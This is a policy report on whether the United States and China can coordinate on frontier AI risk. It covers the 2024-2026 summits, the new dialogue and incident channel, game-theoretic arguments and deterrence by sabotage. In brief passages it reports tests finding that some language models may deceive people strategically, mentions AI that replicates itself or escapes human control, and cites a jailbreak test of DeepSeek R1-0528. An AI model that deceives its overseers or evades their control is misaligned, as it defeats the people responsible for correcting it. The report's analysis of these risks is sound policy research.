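# Can the United States and China coordinate on AI, and would a catastrophe or near miss make it easier?

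## What coordination means and what has been agreed so far

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, often called frontier AI. Since 2024 their governments have talked on and off about the dangers of these systems. Those dangers include attacks on infrastructure, help with making biological weapons, military misuse, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI each time they met, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They have agreed on a regular dialogue and on a line for warning each other of AI incidents. No known agreement between them limits what either country may develop.

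In this report, coordination means two governments pursuing an agreed aim, whether by acting in parallel, exchanging information or accepting binding limits. Both a telephone line and a treaty count. Tractability means how likely effort is to produce coordination that both sides keep to and that lowers the risk. A joint announcement may count as coordination but be little evidence of tractability, because the two sides may never carry it out, or may carry it out without lowering the risk.

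It helps to sort the possible agreements by how much they ask of each government, as rungs on a ladder:

- Talking: officials meet and exchange views on risks. Either side can stop at any time and loses almost nothing by taking part.
- Warning of incidents: each government undertakes to tell the other, over a standing line, about a serious AI event. Both need a shared idea of what counts as serious.
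- Exchanging test methods: the two sides show each other how they examine a model for dangerous abilities before its release. Here they begin to hand over technical knowledge, some of which a rival could put to other uses.
- Parallel rules: each government adopts the same rule, or a similar one, and enforces it at home. Neither inspects the other.
- Verified limits: both accept restrictions on developing or using AI, and each has some means of checking that the other complies.

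A lower rung of coordination can be more useful than a higher one. For example, a working warning line could prevent a war, while a parallel rule that one side quietly ignores might only give the other false comfort.

Most concrete proposals for the two countries stop short of the highest level of coordination. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, a written interview before the Beijing summit, Hass and Kyle Chan discussed what Washington might ask for. Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested an emergency hotline, limited exchange of information about attempted misuse (examples of prompts, patterns of behaviour, types of attacker) and common nonbinding guidelines for deploying frontier models. The guidelines would address the worry that a terrorist or criminal group refused by a model with strict safeguards in one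 country will turn to a less restrictive model in the other. In Chan's view, none of these measures needs broad trust. He thought neither side was likely to accept binding limits on its own military AI capabilities.

### Why these two states

The main reason to start with the United States and China is that most of the strongest AI models are there, and a rule that left out either country would miss some of them. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reported for The Epoch Times that Trump ranked the United States first and China second at a press conference on 20 November and suggested that nobody else was close.

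Chips are the other reason. Developers train and run frontier AI models on compute, meaning specialised chips and computing time. The American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after chips, and Washington uses export controls to decide which of them China may buy. China is building its own supply, with Huawei as its national champion. Neither country has the whole supply chain, because Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips and the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A deal between the United States and China would therefore not settle everything about compute, but it is hard to see how anyone could settle much without them.

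### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The official record begins in November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California to open government talks on AI. On 14 May 2024, officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by the Chinese foreign ministry in Geneva. Both sides described how they approached AI risk. The Americans also raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office, so Geneva counts only as talking, the lowest level of coordination.

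Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that human beings must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting. It comes close to a parallel rule, since each state declared the same principle for its own forces, but it was a political statement with no means of verification. It also required no new commitment from Washington, which had already promised in its 2022 nuclear posture review to keep a human in the loop. Little further cooperation had followed by May 2026, according to *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report published by TAG24.

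### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026 restarted the talks. China made the formal announcement on 19 May, when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Global Times, *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*).

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had already told CNBC during the visit that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and that they would set up a "protocol". His stated purpose was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Guo spoke more broadly of jointly promoting AI development and governance. TAG24 also quoted Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who thought the agenda might be wider than in 2024 and might even include youth employment. The two sides had therefore agreed to talk but had not yet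 publicly agreed on the agenda.

### Washington, September 2026

The AI dialogue began before Xi reached the White House. Chinese and American trade teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, and China's commerce ministry counts their exchange on AI as the first session. According to the ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the dialogue is part of the existing economic and trade consultations and is led by the same people, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng.

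This arrangement gives the AI talks senior officials and a regular timetable, which the 2024 Geneva talks lacked. It also has the same two men negotiating both tariffs and AI risk, so a breakdown over trade could easily end the AI talks too. Sun had recommended in May that the two governments discuss the sale of advanced chips in separate meetings to preserve a good atmosphere.

Xi's state visit ended on Friday 25 September without a single joint document. The White House published its list of results late that night, and the Chinese text followed on Saturday. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduces the American wording, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints it alongside the English version from China's State Council.

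| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree "on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
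| Incidents | Agreement to establish a "communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a "communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two texts match almost clause for clause, which suggests that negotiators worked from a common draft. The most visible difference is that the American text says "super intelligence" where the Chinese text says "AI", though both mean AI in general. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, and on 29 September he signed an order replacing the older term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on that order. Elsewhere "superintelligence" means AI that far surpasses humans, so a reader who took the American text in that sense would wrongly think that the warning line was only for future AI.

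The White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry did not go that far, saying that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, and that all parties could keep discussing the matter as the technology developed. Chinese official statements have continued to use "AI".

The difference between "by November" and "in November" matters even less. The American phrase, "by November", would allow a meeting in October, and on a strict reading might require one, but The Korea Times took it to mean the November summit in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry used a third phrase, "before the end of November". The disagreement about whether that meeting would be the first is slightly more awkward. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the American administration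 considers the November talks the first, whereas the Chinese ministry had already counted a first session in September. The White House's phrase, "the next exchange", fits the Chinese count better.

On the ladder, the dialogue counts as talking and the channel counts as warning of incidents. According to both texts, though, the governments had only agreed to establish the channel. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

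The two governments also agreed in Washington to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This is a separate track between the armed forces. Its working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Chinese defence ministry's description of that meeting, in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), refers to avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation but does not mention AI.

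Beijing does not treat the bilateral dialogue as a replacement for wider arrangements. Asked on 28 September whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance, Guo said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and was also willing to keep up exchanges with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

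### Bessent's speech of 10 November

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American organisation that promotes contact between the two countries, Bessent said the governments also expected to exchange "best practices" for checking advanced models before companies release them, and for making sure that people stay in command. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported the passage in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and AFP quoted the same words in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, its preview of the Shenzhen summit in The Straits Times.

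Such an exchange would take the two countries up to the rung of test methods, but so far it is an American expectation. In the September texts, the governments promise only to exchange views, which could include testing, and Bessent did not say which methods either side would disclose. He also said the governments "are establishing" the incident channel, more than six weeks after the summit that announced it. AFP likewise wrote that Trump and Xi would try in Shenzhen to bring the hotline closer to completion. In the same preview, Chan repeated his doubts about the top of the ladder, calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

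### Shenzhen, 19 November

The Shenzhen meeting needs more careful treatment than the others because the most striking claims about it do not come from an official text.

The Chinese readout was modest. According to Bloomberg's summary in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI and drug control and promised an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase both governments have used since May. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, added that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", a line quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This was Xi's statement of what should happen, and Xinhua did not present it as a joint commitment.

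Washington had published no account of its own when Bloomberg's report appeared on 20 November. That day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, which he counted among the trip's major achievements. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, published on 24 November, states that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

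Bessent is a good witness, since he sat beside Trump at the start of the meeting, but his wording shifted within a single interview. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched" without a human being. The first rule would cover a drone choosing a target, while the last might allow a general to approve an offensive and leave the rest to machines. Without a text, we can't tell which of these rules Xi accepted, if he accepted any in those terms, and "major" has no agreed meaning.

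The 2024 Lima principle covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing. The Shenzhen understanding would reach much further into conventional warfare, but it is publicly known only from one American official's account. If both governments confirmed it in writing, it would be a parallel rule. Even then, it would govern how armed forces use AI, not the development of more capable models.

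Trump's remarks are vaguer still, and name no rule, date or drafting body. He told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to some "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. Frudd reports both statements, along with Trump's condition that regulation must not "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The Epoch Times asked the White House about the agreement but had no reply by publication. According to VOA, Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The guardrails may lead to parallel rules, but so far Trump has only made general remarks about future talks.

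### The November session and Miami

The next session of the AI dialogue was due in the same month as the leaders' meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in a Taiwanese daily on 21 November, said that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and that their teams had been settling the agenda and the list of participants, partly online. Because the report was published before that date, it does not establish that the session took place, and any results, including an exchange of test methods, remain unknown.

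Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported that both confirmed the plan in September. The AI provisions of the September texts extend only to November and include no commitment to reach an AI agreement in Miami. Tensions have since risen. Around 1 December, Washington announced plans for new tariffs and warned companies about the risks of doing business in China, while Beijing restricted exports of some advanced robots, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. The trade truce that Bessent and He negotiated alongside the AI dialogue expires on 10 January 2027.

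## The case that self-interest is enough for an agreement

New tariffs and export curbs make cooperation on AI harder, but analysts in both countries argue that it could survive them because it does not depend on goodwill. Neither government wants terrorists to use AI to design a pathogen. Both countries would suffer if an AI system accidentally attacked a power grid, or if a developer anywhere lost control of a very capable system. Each government therefore has its own reasons to act and can do so without trusting the other.

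### Cooperation without trust

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) gives the most careful version of this argument. Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country keeps developing AI and also reduces the risks, because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. In his view, domestic decisions matter most, and binding agreements would be a bonus.

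Sheehan still sees two uses for talks. Exchanging ways to detect and contain dangerous abilities would make the systems built in both countries safer. Talks would also give each government some idea of what the other is doing about safety, which he calls "mutual awareness". Without it, he argues, each side's leaders will assume the other side has dropped safety to win the race. Thorbecke (2026), a Bloomberg columnist who draws on Sheehan's essay, prefers the term "mutual visibility" in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*.

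Sheehan argues that talks can be informative even if neither side believes what it hears, because they reveal how well the other side understands a risk, which is harder to fake than good intentions. An official can falsely claim to take bioweapons "very seriously", but in a long technical conversation it soon becomes clear whether anyone behind that official has thought about how to test for them. Sheehan concedes that understanding a risk does not guarantee action. His method also seems better suited to specialists than to ministers with prepared statements. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have argued for the same talks on the grounds that they would show Washington where China is advancing and where it is vulnerable. Beijing could presumably learn the same about the United States.

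Some of what the two sides exchange could also make a rival's models more capable. Sheehan would accept a small gain of this kind. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he would want even an adversary to adopt it. The percentages are illustrative, since nobody can yet measure safety that precisely. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the danger of leakage differs from one research area to another.

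To keep the leakage small, Christina Knight and Scott Singer propose in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, that the two countries share how they look for dangers but not what they find. For example, the countries could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that attacks a model to expose its weaknesses, without disclosing which attacks worked. They could also discuss how to run laboratory studies that measure whether AI helps people with varying expertise make a dangerous compound, using a harmless substance in its place. On safeguards, Knight and Singer would limit the talks to tools outside the model, such as content filters and usage restrictions, and exclude anything that requires access to the model's inner workings.

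The argument's main analogy is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete fiercely while following shared safety standards. The analogy works well for product safety, since a crash frightens passengers away from flying in general and a disaster caused by one AI model could similarly discredit others. But Boeing and Airbus come from allied countries whose regulators accept much of each other's work, and neither the United States nor Europe expects a less carefully tested airliner to give it a military advantage over the other. The analogy therefore supports common test methods better than limits on AI capability.

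MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, apply similar reasoning to the format of the official talks. They want technical experts from government agencies to meet regularly and exchange information, with neither side giving anything up in return for what the other does. Their starting list of risks is short:

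- AI that helps with offensive cyberattacks
- AI that makes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build or use
- Unreliable AI, such as a model that writes defective code, causing catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure

They use the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a model because the two governments negotiated only when and where to state a principle each already held. Such an understanding may not change what either government does.

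MacCarthy and Schonander, like Sheehan, also want to keep export controls out of the talks. The official dialogue has already departed from that advice to some degree, since it is part of the trade consultations. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter export controls but thinks that even an escalation would not rule out cooperation on safety. Unlike them, McGuire would like the dialogue to place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

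Michael Chase and William Marcellino of RAND, an American research institute, considered the incentives more broadly. Their paper covers five security problems that could arise from artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental work. The five are decisive new weapons, shifts in national power, amateurs able to build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability between states. RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025), a newsletter on the paper, reports their conclusion that some cooperation would probably help both countries avoid bad outcomes but would take "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort". The self-interest argument fits some of these problems much better than others. Neither government gains if amateurs can build weapons of mass destruction or if AI systems escape control, but each would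 like to be the first to have a decisive weapon.

### Does Beijing see these dangers?

The argument fails if only one government is worried. Chinese regulators have long concentrated on "content security", which means stopping AI from producing politically sensitive or otherwise forbidden material, but there is good evidence that their concerns have widened. AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese authorities published in September 2025, warns that AI could make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons easier to develop, and that it could replicate itself beyond human control. According to Knight and Singer, it also warns that open-source models, which most Chinese developers favour, make it easier for misuse to spread. This last warning is notable because Chinese companies benefit from open-sourcing their models.

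Chinese scientists have found some of these dangers in their own tests. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated 18 large language models in seven areas of extreme risk. Knight and Singer report that it found biological and chemical risks in most of the models, and signs that several might deceive people strategically. These findings resembled those of leading American developers.

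Xi Jinping has also voiced this concern. He devoted one of the four parts of his July 2026 speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai to safety (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). He called for early warning and emergency response systems, and said that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", which Thorbecke connects to Beijing's fear that safety will become another reason to restrict Chinese technology. The speech shows that Xi wants to be seen to care about control, but it is weaker evidence of what he would give up for it, because he was addressing an international audience while China was promoting its own organisation for AI cooperation.

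Sacrifices by Chinese companies would be better evidence. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026), an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that Beijing has sent officials from its internet regulator and its economic planning agency to AI laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. It adds that some Chinese agencies lack the technical capacity to assess such models, while many of the best experts work at institutes with no power to demand access. The companies' record is mixed. Thorbecke cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that monthly Chinese output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

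Scientists from the two countries have gone further than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a statement in Beijing in 2024 that proposed "red lines" for AI development, including AI that replicates itself without human approval and AI that deceives regulators. These meetings are Track 2 talks, which means the participants cannot commit a government. They show that experts can agree on a list of dangers, which might save officials years of work on definitions. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, writes in an essay that the main obstacles to official progress are now political rather than technical, and criticises Beijing for not having publicly set out a clear agenda for the official dialogue.

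### What the two countries' documents have in common

Governments can tailor speeches and joint statements to impress foreigners. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* by comparing what each country tells its own public. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. They excluded international declarations.

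Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line, extracted 430 passages, and labelled each by the risk or governance method it discussed. Two of them then independently graded how far the countries agreed on each topic, and resolved differences in their grades through discussion. They graded overlap as "strong" if most or all of the material showed agreement, "moderate" if it showed some agreement with important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

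| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting industry, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
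| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and compute; liability; pilot projects |

The overlap is wide but strongest on the risks that matter least to the self-interest argument. Bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control fall under dangerous capabilities, where the overlap is only moderate. Within that category, the study found fairly strong agreement on chemical and biological weapons, though American documents mentioned them more often. One draft of a Chinese standard mentioned such weapons, but a later draft did not. Chinese documents showed some concern about AI that evades human control, but American documents discussed it far more.

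Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calculate a formal measure of agreement between the people labelling the passages, and that documents may not show how officials apply the rules. The American half of the study relies heavily on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. China's Framework 2.0, which came out after the study, addresses weapons and self-replication, so the gap on dangerous capabilities may now be smaller.

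Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, looked at public statements by leading technical and policy figures instead. They found experts in both countries worried about AGI, about an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) and about systems that escape human control. Individual experts can speak more freely than regulators, so it is not surprising that they raised more extreme risks, but their statements are weaker evidence of what either state would do.

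### From shared concern to shared action

Two governments can fear the same disaster and still make it more likely. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they both cooperated. In the basic version, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. The prospect of decisive weapons or a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Adding catastrophic risks that both countries share to the model could create some room for cooperation.

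A rough calculation shows why shared risk could matter. Suppose that racing while its rival holds back would give a government an advantage worth A, but would also add a probability p of a disaster that would do it harm equal to L. The government is better off on average holding back if p × L is greater than A. If L is a hundred times A, an added risk of just over 1 percent is enough. But if the rival is already racing, holding back would remove only part of the danger and would leave the government behind, so it might sensibly race too. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and to race otherwise.

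Being able to see what the other side is doing helps both countries much more in an assurance game than in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does better by racing even if it knows the other is holding back. But both governments must also think the risk is high enough to justify holding back, and each must know that the other thinks so. A separate game-theory report from RAND concludes that incentives will favour faster development until coordination is based on such "common knowledge" of the global risks.

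Scott Bessent's public position shows how far the two countries are from this. "We can't pause," he said on 8 September. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, his words describe an assurance game, since they leave open what Washington would do if China were willing. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes this hopeful reading and a gloomier one, that Washington would not change course even if China were willing.

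None of this matters for many safety measures. A country that tests whether its models could help someone make bioweapons protects itself even if its rival tests nothing, and the same goes for better security around the models. Self-interest is enough for these measures, which is why Sheehan's modest programme is plausible. But because each government has reason to take these steps alone, an agreement would mostly add information.

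The argument for slowing down is harder to make. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to discuss moderating the speed of frontier development, and it too says that self-interest can replace trust. It argues that the Chinese Communist Party's first concern is staying in power, that a rogue AI causing nationwide chaos would threaten this, and that Beijing probably expects such an AI to come from an American lab that is rushing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further, arguing that a race to superintelligence, in the usual sense rather than Trump's, could itself provoke a war between great powers, so mutual restraint serves every state involved. If these arguments are right, both governments should prefer that both slow down. But neither argument gives a government a reason to slow down alone, so such an agreement would still require each to believe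 that the other was complying.

The concern is also less shared than it sounds, because each government worries about the other's models. Knight and Singer cite American government research in which standard techniques for bypassing safeguards drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese model, 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American models. That model dates from May 2025 and the tester was not neutral, but the result explains why Washington might see Chinese practice as the problem while Beijing fears American haste. Each side then has a stronger interest in the other's safety measures than in adopting its own.

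### Do motives matter?

Sceptics can accept all the Chinese documents and still doubt what they mean. They suspect that "safety" in Beijing often refers to political control. Siddiqui and colleagues found some support for this. A state-linked Chinese institute tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but listed the topic under content security, alongside gambling and pornography. Sceptics also suspect that Beijing wants safety talks mainly as a way to get American chips or models. China complained about technology restrictions at the Geneva talks in 2024, which gives this suspicion some weight.

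The usual reply is that a safety measure's usefulness doesn't depend on the motive behind it. If a Chinese model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, Americans are safer even if the censor who required the refusal was thinking mainly about public order. The Center for American Progress similarly argues that American developers could benefit from publishing research on keeping AI under control even if Chinese developers published nothing, because Chinese companies might build it into the open models that people download around the world.

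This reply is good but incomplete, because motives affect what a regulator looks for. A content test checks whether a model produces forbidden text. It does not measure whether the model makes a weapon easier to build than it would be with a search engine and a library, and it would probably miss an AI agent that breaks into a computer network without writing anything objectionable. Thorbecke reports that Concordia AI sees Chinese concern moving from the text AI systems can produce to what they can do. If that continues, this part of the objection will weaken.

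The suspicion about chips calls for a different response. Sheehan thinks a government that takes up safety only as a concession will do so half-heartedly, and that Washington should walk away if Chinese officials want only looser export controls. On the Chinese side, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China, and has asked the United States to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress would start the talks by drawing that distinction and defining security threats narrowly. A narrow definition would also make it easier to see whether either side was using safety to pursue something else.

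## The case for relying on a national lead and on deterrence

An American official can believe that Beijing fears runaway AI and still expect a deal to leave the United States worse off. If both countries promised to slow down, one that cheated without being caught would pull ahead. Before Xi's September visit, top American officials doubted that anyone could credibly enforce or verify an agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026), and Trump's team was divided over whether to negotiate with China at all.

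People who reason this way think it is safer to stay ahead. A country with a comfortable lead can stop to test a dangerous model and still be ahead when it resumes. Losing the lead might also be permanent. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, cited in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Many in the industry expect that the first company to master recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, could pull so far ahead that nobody catches up. In that case, Washington could not recover from a broken agreement by racing again.

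### A race with a winner

The Trump administration subtitled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, contrasts this with the Biden years, when officials treated AI as a race that the United States could lead but not necessarily win. An open-ended race leaves time to work on shared dangers, whereas a race that someone can win gives governments a reason to put off most other goals until it is over. Even so, Werbach notes that the Trump administration kept its work on cybersecurity and on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), because failures there could damage national security.

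It isn't clear what winning means, however. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, described the aim as getting people all over the world to use American models on American hardware. That is market share, which a company can lose and win back. The fear of irreversible defeat applies to a race for self-improving AI, not to a race for customers. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) describes the Action Plan as a set of short- and medium-term steps to preserve American advantages, and finds that a comprehensive national strategy has received much less attention. The US government has therefore planned how to keep its lead in more detail than how to use it.

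Scott Bessent made the starkest public case for a national lead at an event on 8 September, where he said that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that there is "no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*, suggests that he was partly addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes, so his words are an imperfect guide to what he would accept in a negotiation.

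Bessent also thinks a lead helps diplomacy. In May he told CNBC that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He may be right, but the United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks produced no results.

Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, sees the current size of the US lead as an obstacle to coordination. According to VOA, he thinks September's results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If China expects to catch up, it has little reason to accept limits now, and the United States has little reason to offer them while its lead is narrow. McGuire still favours talks, which could help both governments understand the risks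 and serve as a confidence-building measure.

His pessimism fits what Trump has said. When Trump agreed with Xi on the warning line, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Beijing's refusal to stay second

The same reasoning leads Chinese officials to distrust limits. An agreement that froze both countries at their current levels would keep the United States ahead indefinitely, and Xi has urged China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. Washington can also cut off anyone who relies on American chips or models, so Beijing would want its own supply however much a chip agreement offered.

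In a September essay, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, called for slower AI development and continued restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the machines to make them. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The complaint has some basis, because Amodei asks China to cooperate on a slower pace while also proposing to keep it behind. A post by the state broadcaster CCTV, quoted by the Center for American Progress, had already said that before any talks, Washington must prove that any rules bind American companies as effectively as Chinese ones.

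Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, put the refusal more bluntly in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*: "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance." He pointed to China's control of rare earths as a means of preventing it. Gao doesn't speak for the government, but Chen Yixin, China's top spy, does. In mid-September Chen published an essay warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control and accusing "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hold back other countries' innovation. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the warning about control reflected what Xi's government thinks in private. Chinese leaders, like American leaders, apparently fear both the technology and coming second.

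### Sabotage as a substitute for a treaty

If neither government will accept second place or trust a treaty, each might still hold back out of fear of the other. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed this form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They use "superintelligence" in the usual sense, not Trump's.

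*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a rival with sole control of a superintelligent AI could dominate everyone else, and that a rival that lost control of one could endanger everyone else. Other great powers would sabotage the project rather than wait to find out which would happen, either by quietly corrupting a training run or by physically destroying data centres. Since each government expects this, none attempts to seize a monopoly. The strategy also includes keeping AI capabilities away from terrorists and keeping the United States competitive, but it relies mainly on deterrence.

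MAIM is appealing because it seems to require neither trust nor a signed agreement, only the spies and hackers that both states already employ. But it depends on four things going right, and Mazarr finds problems with all of them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay that draws on an earlier critique he wrote with two colleagues.

Deterrence requires each government to detect the other's bid in time. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its computers are doing. Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

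The two governments must also agree on what counts as a bid. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", none of which stands out as the moment to attack. Without an agreed line, the leader might unknowingly cross the follower's, or the follower might strike in response to an ordinary product release. The governments could agree on a line by discussing their most sensitive projects in some detail, but then MAIM would require much of the coordination it is supposed to replace.

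Deterrence also depends on the sabotage working. Mazarr and his colleagues argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. This objection is weaker against covert operations, which might need to reach only one project. But corrupting a training run only delays a project, because engineers can start the run again. Sabotage would also need a high success rate to deter a government if the prize is as large as Bessent says. Suppose that dominance is worth ten times what a wrecked project costs. On average, a government would then gain by pursuing dominance unless its rivals could stop more than ten in eleven attempts. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could probably block it, so fear of sabotage might encourage a faster, more secret race.

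Finally, the victim must put up with the damage. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, points out in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the victim of a cyberattack, sabotage or assassination may not be able to tell who did it. An attacker who hopes to escape blame is harder to deter. The victim could also mistake an ordinary technical failure for an attack and retaliate. Mazarr and his colleagues foresaw "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

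Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could still retaliate after a surprise attack, so neither gained by striking first. MAIM instead relies on states striking first to enforce its rules.

### Would second place be fatal?

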